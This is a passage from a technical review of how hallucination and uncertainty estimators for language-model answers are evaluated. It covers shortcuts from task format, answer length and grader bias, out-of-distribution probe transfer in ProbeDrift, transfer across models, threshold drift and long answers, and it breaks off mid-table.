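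The problem can also arise within one task if some prompts are harder than others. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) therefore distinguishes AUROC pooled over all outputs from AUROC computed within each output.

### What remains within each task

A detector can exploit the difference between tasks only if it can distinguish the tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise the data-to-text task, whose prompts contain JSON, from the last token's hidden state at the last layer of Llama 2 7B. It reached an AUC of 1.0, so a probe on hidden states can easily use the task as a shortcut.

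The scores on each task show more clearly how much the detectors depend on the shortcut. The table includes a classifier built on a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents hidden states as a larger set of mostly inactive features. The SAPLMA figures come from Dubanowska and colleagues' own run, which had a higher pooled AUROC (0.749) than the published one.

| Detector (Llama 2 7B) | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | Pooled |
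|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task rule | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.712 |
| ReDeEP (token) | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.682 | 0.523 | 0.641 | 0.699 |
| Sparse autoencoder classifier | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.618 | 0.711 |

ReDeEP and SAPLMA both do worse on each task alone than on the pooled tasks. With 150 answers per task, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.05 to 0.06, so ReDeEP's 0.395 on data-to-text is not clearly worse than guessing, while its 0.636 on questions is probably a real but modest signal. The logistic regression scores between 0.64 and 0.69 on each task, so it has learned something about hallucinations besides the format, although it too gains at least 0.1 from pooling. Its scores are for its best layer and may be slightly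 too high as a result.

The same caution applies to Rathmayr and colleagues' RAGTruth probe, even when each answering model is scored separately, because separate scoring doesn't remove the differences between tasks.

### Transfer between RAGTruth and SQuAD

If a detector relies on the task format, it should fail when all prompts have the same format. Dubanowska and colleagues tested this on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They had each model answer from the passage and used Llama 3 70B to grade the results against the reference answers. The table gives AUCs for Llama 2 7B.

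| Detector | In-domain, RAGTruth | In-domain, SQuAD | RAGTruth to SQuAD | SQuAD to RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.686 | 0.514 | 0.448 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.658 | 0.503 | 0.484 |
| Sparse autoencoder classifier | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | – | 0.552 | – |

Transfer between SQuAD and RAGTruth was close to chance in both directions, even though SQuAD resembles RAGTruth's question-answering task. Transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks was also poor. A logistic regression trained on one task had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56 on the other two. The best AUC for any detector with this model was 0.653, for SAPLMA trained on summaries and tested on data-to-text.

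ReDeEP isn't trained in the usual sense, but it has settings to tune. With Llama 3 8B, its AUC on Dolly, another set of answers based on source text, was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

The near-chance AUCs probably overstate the loss, because Dubanowska and colleagues seem to have computed some of them from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. For the first three detectors in the table, the AUC matches the average of the accuracy on wrong answers and the accuracy on right ones, which is the value that yes-or-no predictions give. A detector that flags every SQuAD answer then gets exactly 0.5, even if its scores still rank the answers fairly well, so a badly placed threshold could explain part of the drop. The threshold can't explain SAPLMA's result. SAPLMA flagged every hallucinated answer on SQuAD and nearly every sound one, so yes-or-no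 predictions would have given an AUC of about 0.5. Its AUC was 0.552, which must have been computed from scores.

### Answer length and biased labels

Length is a second shortcut in RAGTruth. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, the share of Llama 2 13B's answers that contain a hallucination rises from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Counting tokens gives an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, better than any of the 46 uncertainty estimators compared. Within each fifth, the count is close to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57. People marked the errors in RAGTruth, so the link between length and error is real. A longer answer has more room for an unsupported sentence, and length may also partly indicate the task.

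Automatic labels create a further problem, because the grading itself can depend on the answer's length. The usual version of ROUGE-L is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that match the reference and the share of the reference's words that match the answer. If the reference is "amoxicillin", the answer "It is amoxicillin" scores 0.5, but "The recommended first choice is amoxicillin" scores 0.29 and counts as wrong under the common cut-off of 0.3.

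Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what labelling errors do to AUROC. Let $A$ be the true AUROC, $a$ the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and $b$ the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to

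$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(a+b-1)(A-0.5).$$

With $a=b=0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every estimator's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the best estimator still has the highest AUROC on average.

That protection disappears when the labelling errors and the score both depend on length. For example, if half of 100 short answers and half of 100 long answers are right, a score that is high for long answers and low for short ones has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks 30 of the 50 right long answers as wrong, the long answers are labelled 80 wrong and 20 right, while the short ones remain 50 wrong and 50 right. Counting pairs as in the two-task example then gives an AUROC of (4,000 + 800 + 1,250)/9,100 = 0.66. The score looks moderately useful even though it has no information about correctness, and a score that falls with length would look worse than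 guessing, at 0.34.

Santilli and colleagues found this effect when they tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of grading answers, on four datasets and four models. Counting tokens or characters was competitive with real uncertainty methods when labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when a language model or AlignScore graded the answers. These two graders also agreed best with human ratings of 450 of the answers.

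Spread scores can have this problem too. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for a Llama model and 0.89 for a Mistral model. The table shows AUROCs on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, with labels from ROUGE-L and from GPT-4o mini as judge.

| Score and answering model | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.816 | 0.686 |
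| EigenScore, Mistral 7B | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Semantic entropy, Mistral 7B | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With both models, EigenScore beats semantic entropy when answers are labeled with ROUGE-L but loses to it when they are labeled with the judge. Nguyen et al., Phillips et al. and Li et al. all used ROUGE-L labels for at least some datasets, so the small differences between their spread scores may partly reflect how the scores vary with length.

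Answer length can remain informative even with better labels. In the same study, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.72 under the judge's labels when the prompt included example answers, compared with 0.75 and 0.69 for EigenScore. This conflicts with Santilli and colleagues' finding that length ranked last. They asked for one brief, complete sentence, which may have left less variation in length. The usefulness of length therefore seems to depend on the prompt, and a clinic that rewords its prompt could lose the signal.

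### Wording as a shortcut

Wrong answers can also differ from right ones in style, particularly when someone wrote them for a benchmark. In TruthfulQA, six surface features such as negation and word count separate the two with an AUC of 0.715 (*Judging by the Cover* (2026)). In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the false answers, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report in *PARALLAX* that a control comparing only the words of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98. Their probe on hidden states scored 0.96, but only 0.62 when the model generated its answers freely. Style could also explain why Chundru and Biswas's classifier barely needed the source document to detect false answers in HaluEval.

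### Four checks, in order

1. Report each task separately, and each answering model if there are several. Leave the pooled figure out of any comparison between estimators. Halving the standard error of 0.05 takes about 600 graded answers per task instead of 150.

2. Run a rule that uses only task and length. The clinic can divide its training answers by task and into five length groups, record the error rate in each cell, and use that rate as the score for new answers. An estimator that can't beat this rule adds nothing to it. Such rules can be very strong: in *HalluPrism* (2026), the name of the dataset alone predicted types of failure in image-and-text models with an AUROC of 0.976. It also helps to compare right and wrong answers of similar length. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, matched them by word count, which reduced the AUROC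 of length to between 0.50 and 0.53. Perplexity still scored 0.81 to 0.91, though on errors that a model had inserted on request. On RAGTruth's question-answering task alone, perplexity averaged 0.58 and the distance between the embeddings of answer and source scored 0.52.

3. Compare the estimator with a linear probe and with MSP, using the same answers and labels. MSP shows whether training is worth the trouble at all, and the linear probe shows whether a more complicated method is. In Dubanowska and colleagues' tests with Llama 2 7B, logistic regression beat ReDeEP on all three tasks. Many papers skip this step. Stacey and colleagues found that 61% of the papers they surveyed lacked a strong trained baseline and 46% lacked a strong untrained one. A clinic without access to its model's internals can run both baselines on an open model that reads the finished answers.

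4. Audit a sample of labels by hand. Labels affect the measured in-domain result and also how well a probe seems to transfer. The clinic could draw 50 answers at random from each of four groups (short or long, labelled right or wrong) and have pharmacists grade them without seeing the automatic label. If 5% of the short answers labelled wrong turn out to be right, but 30% of the long ones do, the grader penalises length and the clinic should replace it before comparing any scores. A language model is usually the better grader, but it should not be the model that also produces the uncertainty score, because the two could then share the same mistakes.

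## Testing on a new dataset, task or language model

An estimator can pass all four checks and still fail on questions from another source. A clinic that built its estimator on cardiology questions may later use it in other departments or on summaries of patient records, or replace the language model that writes the answers. The near-chance transfer between RAGTruth and SQuAD suggested this risk, but it came from one pair of datasets. Stacey and colleagues built ProbeDrift to measure how performance falls as the training data become less like the test data.

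### ProbeDrift's five settings

Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on six datasets. In all the main comparisons, they trained each probe on 1,800 labelled answers. Answers average about two words in SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, and about 37 words in XSum, CNN/DailyMail and PubmedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. The long answers in this study are therefore only a sentence or two, so answers of hundreds of words need separate tests.

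For the SciQ test questions, the five training sets were:

1. 1,800 answers from SciQ itself;
2. 200 answers from each of nine other datasets, which included trivia, medical questions and news summaries;
3. 1,800 answers from MedQUAD, a set of medical questions;
4. 600 summaries from each of three summarisation datasets;
5. 1,800 summaries of chat conversations from a dataset called SamSum.

SamSum and MedQUAD swapped places when the test set was a summarisation dataset. Each row of the table gives PRR averaged over three test datasets, with Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model. The last two short-answer rows are Vazhentsev and colleagues' distance methods.

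| Answers | Estimator | In-domain | Mixture of other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | MSP (untrained) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Short | SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short | SAPLMA, top layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Short | Uncertainty head | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
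| Short | Relative distances | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Short | Rank-based mix with MSP | 0.61 | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Long | MSP (untrained) | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Long | SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long | Uncertainty head | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the best probe scores 0.06 above MSP in distribution but 0.25 below it out of distribution. A clinic that moved such a probe to a new task would do better to ignore its 1,800 labels and use the model's own probabilities. Across Llama and Gemma 2 9B, the only trained method that beat MSP on short answers in any OOD setting was a version of the rank-based mix that uses plain Mahalanobis distances. It reached 0.59 with Llama when trained on the mixture.

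The rank-based mix also has a flaw in its design. It relies on MSP alone for familiar answers and brings in the trained distance score for unfamiliar ones, which is where that score is least reliable. (Stacey and colleagues' own method, Hybrid Back-Off, shifts the weight the other way.)

On long answers, SAPLMA's PRR falls from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12 out of distribution. MSP can't replace SAPLMA here because it is useless on long answers even in distribution.

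The decline isn't steady. SAPLMA did worse on short answers after training on MedQUAD than after training on summaries, although MedQUAD is also a question-answering dataset. The gap was especially large on CoQA, where the PRR was 0.03 after training on MedQUAD and 0.33 after training on the three summarisation datasets. MedQUAD's questions are medical and its answers often run to paragraphs, so it may be less similar to CoQA than the shared task suggests. A shared subject doesn't guarantee transfer either. PubmedQA also consists of medical questions, but a probe trained on MedQUAD scored only 0.06 on it, against 0.39 for one trained on PubmedQA.

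Some of the unevenness is noise. Stacey and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with five random seeds, on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA. In the setting with several datasets from a different task, SAPLMA's PRR averaged 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.30 in the single run used for the main results. The table may therefore slightly overstate SAPLMA's PRR. Differences of less than 0.1 between two OOD settings mean little, but the drop from 0.63 is much too large to be noise.

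### Choices that matter only after a shift

The choice of layer and token hardly affects in-domain results. The next table gives the PRR of the same SAPLMA probes on other data, averaged over six answering models and three datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA).

| Input to the probe | In-domain | Mixture of other datasets | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average of response tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
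| Twelve layers earlier, same average | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Last layer, same average | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last response token only | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

A clinic that tested only on its own data would see a difference of 0.04 between the middle layer and the last, and of 0.02 between averaging the tokens and taking the last one, so it might reasonably pick whichever was easier to compute. On a different task, little discrimination remains, and using either the last layer or the last token removes more than half of it.

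Using the middle layer is only a rule of thumb. With Qwen 2.5 3B, the middle layer scored 0.61 in-domain and 0.09 after training on the mixture, while the layer eight positions later scored 0.67 and 0.34. The in-domain test identified the better layer in this case.

The choice of input signal also matters more when a probe is trained on a different task. For Llama and Gemma together, a probe on attention weights scored almost as well as a probe on middle-layer hidden states, both in-domain (0.54 against 0.58) and with mixed training data (0.28 against 0.29). After training on a different task, the attention probe scored 0.13 and the hidden-state probe 0.25. Probes that used only token probabilities, or only the share of attention going to the prompt, did worse than random rejection on a different task.

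The design of the classifier made less difference, except in how its weights were fitted. Stacey and colleagues fitted the same linear model in two ways. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, gave PRRs of 0.52 in-domain and 0.26 on a different task. Solving directly for the weights with the smallest training error gave 0.39 and 0.05. The exact solution fits chance patterns in the 1,800 examples, whereas gradient descent usually stops before fitting them as closely, which would explain the difference. Penalising large weights raised the exact solution's PRRs only slightly, to 0.44 and 0.11.

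More labels from the same sources don't solve the problem either. With four times the data, the Llama middle-layer probe improved from 0.59 to 0.62 in-domain and from 0.30 to 0.32 on a different task. With twice the data, it scored 0.17 on the different task, which again shows how noisy these scores are.

*Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022), which predates the current generation of language models, found that uncertainty estimates on OOD data could get worse as the training set grew. The study trained eight kinds of classifier on samples of different sizes, for intent recognition in English, name recognition in Danish and part-of-speech tagging in Finnish. Its OOD tests included tweets, poetry and hospital records. The uncertainty estimates came from the classifiers themselves rather than from probes on a separate model, so the finding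 doesn't carry over directly to probes. But it is a reason not to assume that more training data from one domain will improve uncertainty estimates in another.

### How much of the fall comes from the grading

The results so far use AlignScore to both train and test the probes. Stacey and colleagues also graded the test answers with GPT-5, and SAPLMA's performance fell less under those grades.

| Answers and grader | In-domain | Mixture of other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
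|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, AlignScore | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short, GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Long, AlignScore | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long, GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

In the furthest setting, the probe keeps 66% of its in-domain PRR on short answers under GPT-5's grades and 51% under AlignScore's. Most of the difference comes from SciQ, where GPT-5's grades raise the probe's PRR in that setting from 0.35 to 0.61, compared with a rise from 0.33 to 0.38 on TriviaQA. GPT-5 gave full marks to 91% of SciQ answers, so the SciQ result depends on fewer than 90 imperfect answers out of 1,000. The smaller drop under GPT-5's grades also doesn't show that the probe is worth using, because MSP's PRR might rise under them too, as it does with other graders. On short answers, it rises from 0.57 under AlignScore to 0.63 under ROUGE-L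 and 0.69 under exact match.

For long answers, the labels may be the larger problem. One of the researchers compared pairs of answers without seeing the automatic grades, continuing until they had a clear preference in 50 pairs per dataset. The researchers measured how well each automatic grader agreed with these preferences using Somers' D, which is 1 if the grader always scores the person's preferred answer higher and 0 if it agrees as often as it disagrees. AlignScore reached 0.84 on both SciQ and TriviaQA but only 0.32 on XSum. GPT-5 reached 0.80 on SciQ, 0.94 on TriviaQA and 0.52 on XSum. These figures are rough because they rely on one person and 50 pairs per dataset, but a probe trained on AlignScore's grades for summaries is clearly learning from weak labels.

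On PubmedQA, changing the training labels made a large difference. When GPT-5 graded both the training and the test answers, SAPLMA scored 0.69 in-domain, 0.31 after training on the mixture and 0.46 after training on a different task. A probe trained on AlignScore labels and tested with GPT-5 scored 0.36, 0.32 and 0.06 in the same three settings. Poor labels therefore explain some of the collapse on long answers.

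Using the same grader for the training labels and the test is also risky, because a probe can learn the grader's biases along with correctness. The probe trained on GPT-5's labels scored −0.35 in-domain when ROUGE-L graded the test, so the two graders must score answers quite differently. Llama answers some PubmedQA questions with only "yes" or "no", and AlignScore gives those answers low scores. A probe could therefore do well under AlignScore partly by recognising one-word answers.

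### Why a probe stops working

A probe might fail on new data because the hidden states there contain no information about whether an answer is correct, or because they encode that information differently. Stacey and colleagues' evidence favours the second explanation. Linear probes still worked when trained and tested on each dataset separately, so the hidden states contained the information on the new data too.

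To see what changed, they used partial least squares to find the two directions in Llama's hidden states that best predicted AlignScore on the training answers, then projected the test answers onto them. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between prediction and AlignScore was 0.54 with in-domain training, 0.26 with training on the mixture and 0.27 with training on a different task. On PubmedQA, the corresponding correlations were 0.35, −0.07 and −0.09. In their plots, good and bad answers form partly separate groups with in-domain training and largely overlap in the other two cases.

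A simple model shows how this can happen. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the vector from the average right answer to the average wrong one, and suppose both groups scatter around their averages with a variance of 1 in every direction. For a linear probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the scores of a wrong and a right answer then differ by $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta}$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\|\mathbf{w}\|$, so

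$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta}}{\sqrt{2}\,\|\mathbf{w}\|}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|\cos\varphi}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ is the angle between $\mathbf{w}$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. In-domain training makes that angle close to zero. Suppose right and wrong answers are 1.5 units apart on both the old and the new data, but in different directions.

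| Angle between the old and new directions | AUROC of the old probe on new data | AUROC of a probe retrained on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 60° | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 120° | 0.30 | 0.86 |

The last row corresponds to the negative PRRs in ProbeDrift, where a probe ranks right answers as more doubtful than wrong ones.

This diagnosis doesn't explain why the direction changes. The model may represent correctness differently when it summarises than when it answers trivia. Or it may have one common representation that the probe never isolated, because something else in the training data, such as the topic, predicted errors just as well. The plots would look the same in either case. Mixed training data gave better results on short answers, which lends some support to a shared component, since a feature that predicts errors by coincidence in one dataset is unlikely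 to do so in nine. Changes in what AlignScore scores highly could also rotate the direction without any change in the model.

### Why earlier papers found good transfer

Seven of the sixteen papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed introduced a trained method and reported that, on average, it beat every baseline OOD. Much of their conflict with ProbeDrift comes from what they counted as OOD.

Vazhentsev and colleagues trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, which is the mildest shift in ProbeDrift. ProbeDrift also finds that the rank-based mixes do fairly well in that setting, with PRRs of 0.47 and 0.59 for Llama, but both fall below zero when the training data is a single dataset from the same task. Shelmanov and colleagues tested their uncertainty heads on new subjects, but kept to the same task and to texts that a model had written for the experiment.

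A "new" dataset can closely resemble the training data. In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason about whether a statement was true. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of that reasoning, using the model's stated confidence as the label. A probe trained on statements about animals was 91.8% accurate on statements about cities, almost as good as one trained on cities (93.8%). But both sets come from Azaria and Mitchell's collection of simple factual sentences. The same Llama model was also 91.3% accurate on the city statements when asked directly whether each was true, and 92.0% accurate with step-by-step reasoning. The probe's input already contained the model's verdict, so the probe could transfer well just by reproducing it.

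The same method lost more accuracy when the test data differed more from the training data. A probe trained on cities was 57.1% accurate on Wikipedia article continuations written by Falcon, another language model, compared with 67.6% for a probe trained on Falcon's own texts.

Nearby test sets are only part of the explanation, since four of the seven papers also tested on a different task. Another problem is that none of the seven compared its method with both a strong score based on token probabilities and a strong probe on middle-layer hidden states, so a method can beat every baseline in its paper and still do worse than MSP.

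Stacey and colleagues retested one of the four, a probe that Obeso and colleagues had trained on 10,000 examples with labels for individual names and other entities. Its PRR averaged 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones, no better than SAPLMA's OOD results. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe because the retest treated each whole answer as a single entity.

### Six subjects and a sparse set of neurons

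Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by finding the few parts of a model that are involved in errors everywhere. Earlier work identified "hallucination neurons", fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers, whose activity predicts wrong answers to trivia questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested whether the same neurons predict errors in other fields.

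The researchers used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six fields: trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and faults in code. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the length of its output weight vector to measure how much the neuron adds to the model's residual stream. On these values they trained logistic regression classifiers with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, leaving a small set of neurons. They trained each classifier on one field and tested it on all six.

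The average AUROC was 0.783 within a field (95% CI 0.742 to 0.821) and 0.563 across fields (95% CI 0.545 to 0.581). The across-field average kept about a fifth of the within-field improvement over chance (0.5). For code, the AUROC was only 0.585 even without a shift.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that a model's hallucinations involve different neurons for different kinds of knowledge. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the six datasets differ in task as well as subject. The finance questions ask for a sentence's sentiment, the legal ones ask the model to choose a court's holding, and the code ones ask whether a program has a vulnerability. Misjudging a sentence's sentiment is also not usually called a hallucination.

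The selected neurons also varied a lot when the data stayed the same. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier with different random seeds, the overlap between the selected sets (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either) averaged 0.47. With over 300,000 neurons to choose from and only 1,000 questions, many different sets will predict the labels about equally well, and some will include neurons that match the labels by coincidence. The low transfer therefore doesn't prove that models lack a common signal of error, but a clinic would still need to test a detector built on one department's questions before using it in another.

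### Replacing the language model

ProbeDrift changes the data and keeps the answering model. In a pilot reported in *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead of the data. They trained a small neural network on one model's hidden states and applied it to another's, for five pairs of models. When the vectors differed in length, they spread the coordinates evenly over a longer vector and filled the gaps with zeros. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52.

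Such a result is almost inevitable, because the coordinates of two models' vectors have no particular relation to each other. Question-and-answer pairs with similar vectors in one model do tend to have similar vectors in the other, but only partly, and a probe can't use this because its weights apply to coordinates. For each of 5,000 pairs, Deng and colleagues found the ten pairs with the most similar vectors in each model. The two lists shared 3% to 11% of their entries, against 0.2% expected by chance.

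Deng and colleagues therefore computed features from the distances between vectors within one model, across its layers, tokens and blocks of coordinates. A classifier trained on these features had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 when transferred to another model. The source and target models seem to have answered the same questions in this pilot. If so, part of the gain could come from recognising questions that are hard for any model, which wouldn't help with new questions.

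The full method, CHORD, learns which of those relations to use and trains on several models at once. The main test used models from two families for training and a third family for testing. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over seven datasets, after training on Qwen and Ministral models.

| Estimator | Trained on other models' answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.52 |
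| Semantic entropy probe | yes | 0.52 |
| Perplexity | no | 0.65 |
| EigenScore | no | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.71 |
| CHORD | yes | 0.81 |

The two rows on semantic entropy show that the measure itself still works after a change of model, while the probe trained to predict it is barely better than guessing. CHORD's result is impressive, but its training and test questions came from the same distribution, so the result covers a new model but not a new subject.

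A clinic that expects to frequently change models has two simpler options. It can compute a score from sampled answers or take hidden states from a fixed observer model, as Rathmayr and colleagues did, so that the coordinates stay the same. Either option still needs a new test when the model changes, because the new model may write in a different style and make different mistakes.

### Questions that are new to the language model

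Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, tested another kind of shift, in which the questions are unfamiliar to the model. They compared twelve uncertainty methods on Llama 2 7B, using three datasets. Two familiar ones, CoQA and bAbIQA, supply a text that contains the answer. The third, ALCUNA, asks about made-up entities that can't have appeared in any training data.

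Wang and colleagues conclude that methods based on token probabilities work best on familiar data, while distance-based methods and P(true) work better on unfamiliar data. Their results on ALCUNA support this only with some graders. The table gives PRR for the same answers graded in three ways. For the third, students marked a sample of 600.

| Method | ROUGE-L | Gemma 7B as judge | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
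| Average token entropy | 0.728 | −0.131 | 0.711 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.647 |
| MSP | 0.607 | −0.368 | 0.512 |
| Robust density estimation | −0.123 | −0.085 | 0.395 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.242 | 0.414 | 0.334 |
| P(true) | 0.110 | −0.032 | 0.334 |

Mahalanobis distance is the best of the twelve methods by Gemma's grades but ties for tenth by the students'. P(true) isn't among the best under any of the three sets of grades. Wang and colleagues prefer Gemma's grades because they found them close to the human ones, but this is hard to reconcile with MSP's scores of −0.368 and 0.512 under the two. The prompt for ALCUNA allowed the model to reply "I don't know", which the study counts as the best answer. If the graders didn't all treat this reply the same way, the rankings could easily reverse.

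The students' grades also show that errors are not always harder to detect on unfamiliar questions. PRR was higher on ALCUNA than on CoQA for both MSP (0.512 versus 0.155) and average token entropy (0.711 versus 0.168). When a model has never encountered an entity, its probabilities may well indicate that it is guessing. The distances also did better on ALCUNA than on CoQA but remained well behind the simple scores.

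### Thresholds on new data

An estimator may need a new threshold even if it still ranks answers well. If all hidden states on the new data shift by the same vector $\mathbf{s}$, the scores of a linear probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ all change by $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{s}$, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

Bakman and colleagues tested how well thresholds for 19 methods work on new data. They set each threshold to catch a chosen share of the errors in 500 answers, then measured the share of errors it caught in 1,000 answers to TriviaQA questions. They did this for every target from 0 to 100% and averaged the gap between the target and the share caught. A method whose thresholds flagged nothing on the new data would have an average gap of 0.5. The table gives the gaps for five methods with Llama 3 8B. Eccentricity is a spread score based on the pairwise similarities between sampled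 answers.

| Method | Threshold from other trivia questions | From real search questions | From mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(true) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| EigenScore | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |

When the threshold is set on other trivia questions, all five methods come within about five percentage points of the target. Only four of the 19 methods stayed below 0.10 in every trivia test with both Llama and GPT-4o mini: semantic entropy, eccentricity, a version of eccentricity that scores each answer separately, and MARS, a weighted average of token probabilities. EigenScore's gap is probably large because its values rise with answer length, and worked solutions to mathematics problems are much longer than trivia answers.

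These gaps concern only the share of errors caught, which doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the share of flags that are false alarms does. Even if a threshold catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones everywhere, its usefulness per 1,000 answers depends heavily on the error rate.

| Error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are errors | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
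|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20 | 195 | 9% | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 74% | 592 | 52 | 92% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 93% | 744 | 14 | 98% | 0.88 | 0.96 |

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) measured the error rates of four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, on multiple-choice science questions, real search questions and questions about common misconceptions. Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 on one dataset, applied it to the others, and averaged the results over six detection methods. Thresholds chosen on either the search or the misconception questions, where the models made more errors, had an F1 of 0.06 on the multiple-choice questions. Thresholds seemed to transfer well between the search and misconception questions, with F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.85.

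That apparent success is misleading, because flagging every answer would have given 0.85 and 0.96. The result for the multiple-choice questions is also unreliable, since only 5 of those 200 answers were wrong. But the arithmetic in the table holds for any detector. If the clinic moves from a model that gets a third of its answers wrong to one that gets 3% wrong, pharmacists will spend most of their time on false alarms, even if the estimator is as good as before.

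## Testing on long answers

Researchers call answers of very different lengths "long". Those that Stacey and colleagues tested average about 37 words, while those that Bhardwaj and colleagues used to test semantic isotropy are about 500 words, closer to the length of a discharge letter. ProbeDrift's poor results on long answers therefore don't show how well an estimator will work on discharge letters. A long answer can also be mostly right, so an estimator has to measure how much of it is wrong or find the wrong part.

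### What an average keeps and loses

Suppose a letter makes $m$ claims, each with a vector of length 1, and the letter's embedding points in the direction of their average. If the claims are unrelated, their vectors are perpendicular. Now take two letters that share all but $k$ of their claims. Each shared claim adds 1 to the dot product of the two sums, every other pair of claims adds 0, and each sum has length $\sqrt{m}$. The cosine is therefore

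$$\cos=\frac{m-k}{\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{m}}=1-\frac{k}{m}.$$

If one claim in a 30-claim note changes, such as the dose of a drug, the cosine is still 0.967. In a note with three claims, the same change would lower it to 0.667.

The cosine depends only on the share of claims that changed, so an embedding like this can reflect how much of a letter varies between samples, but not which claim varies. The table shows the model's results for ten sampled letters of 30 claims each. Its third column gives the semantic isotropy score, which is the normalised entropy from the section on spread scores.

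| The ten letters contain | Cosine between any two | Isotropy score | Share of claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 30 true claims | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| The same 29 true claims and one invented claim that differs each time | 0.967 | 0.09 | 3% |
| The same 20 true claims and ten invented claims that differ each time | 0.667 | 0.55 | 33% |
| The same 20 true claims and ten other true claims that differ each time | 0.667 | 0.55 | 0% |
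| The same 20 true claims and the same ten false ones | 1 | 0 | 33% |

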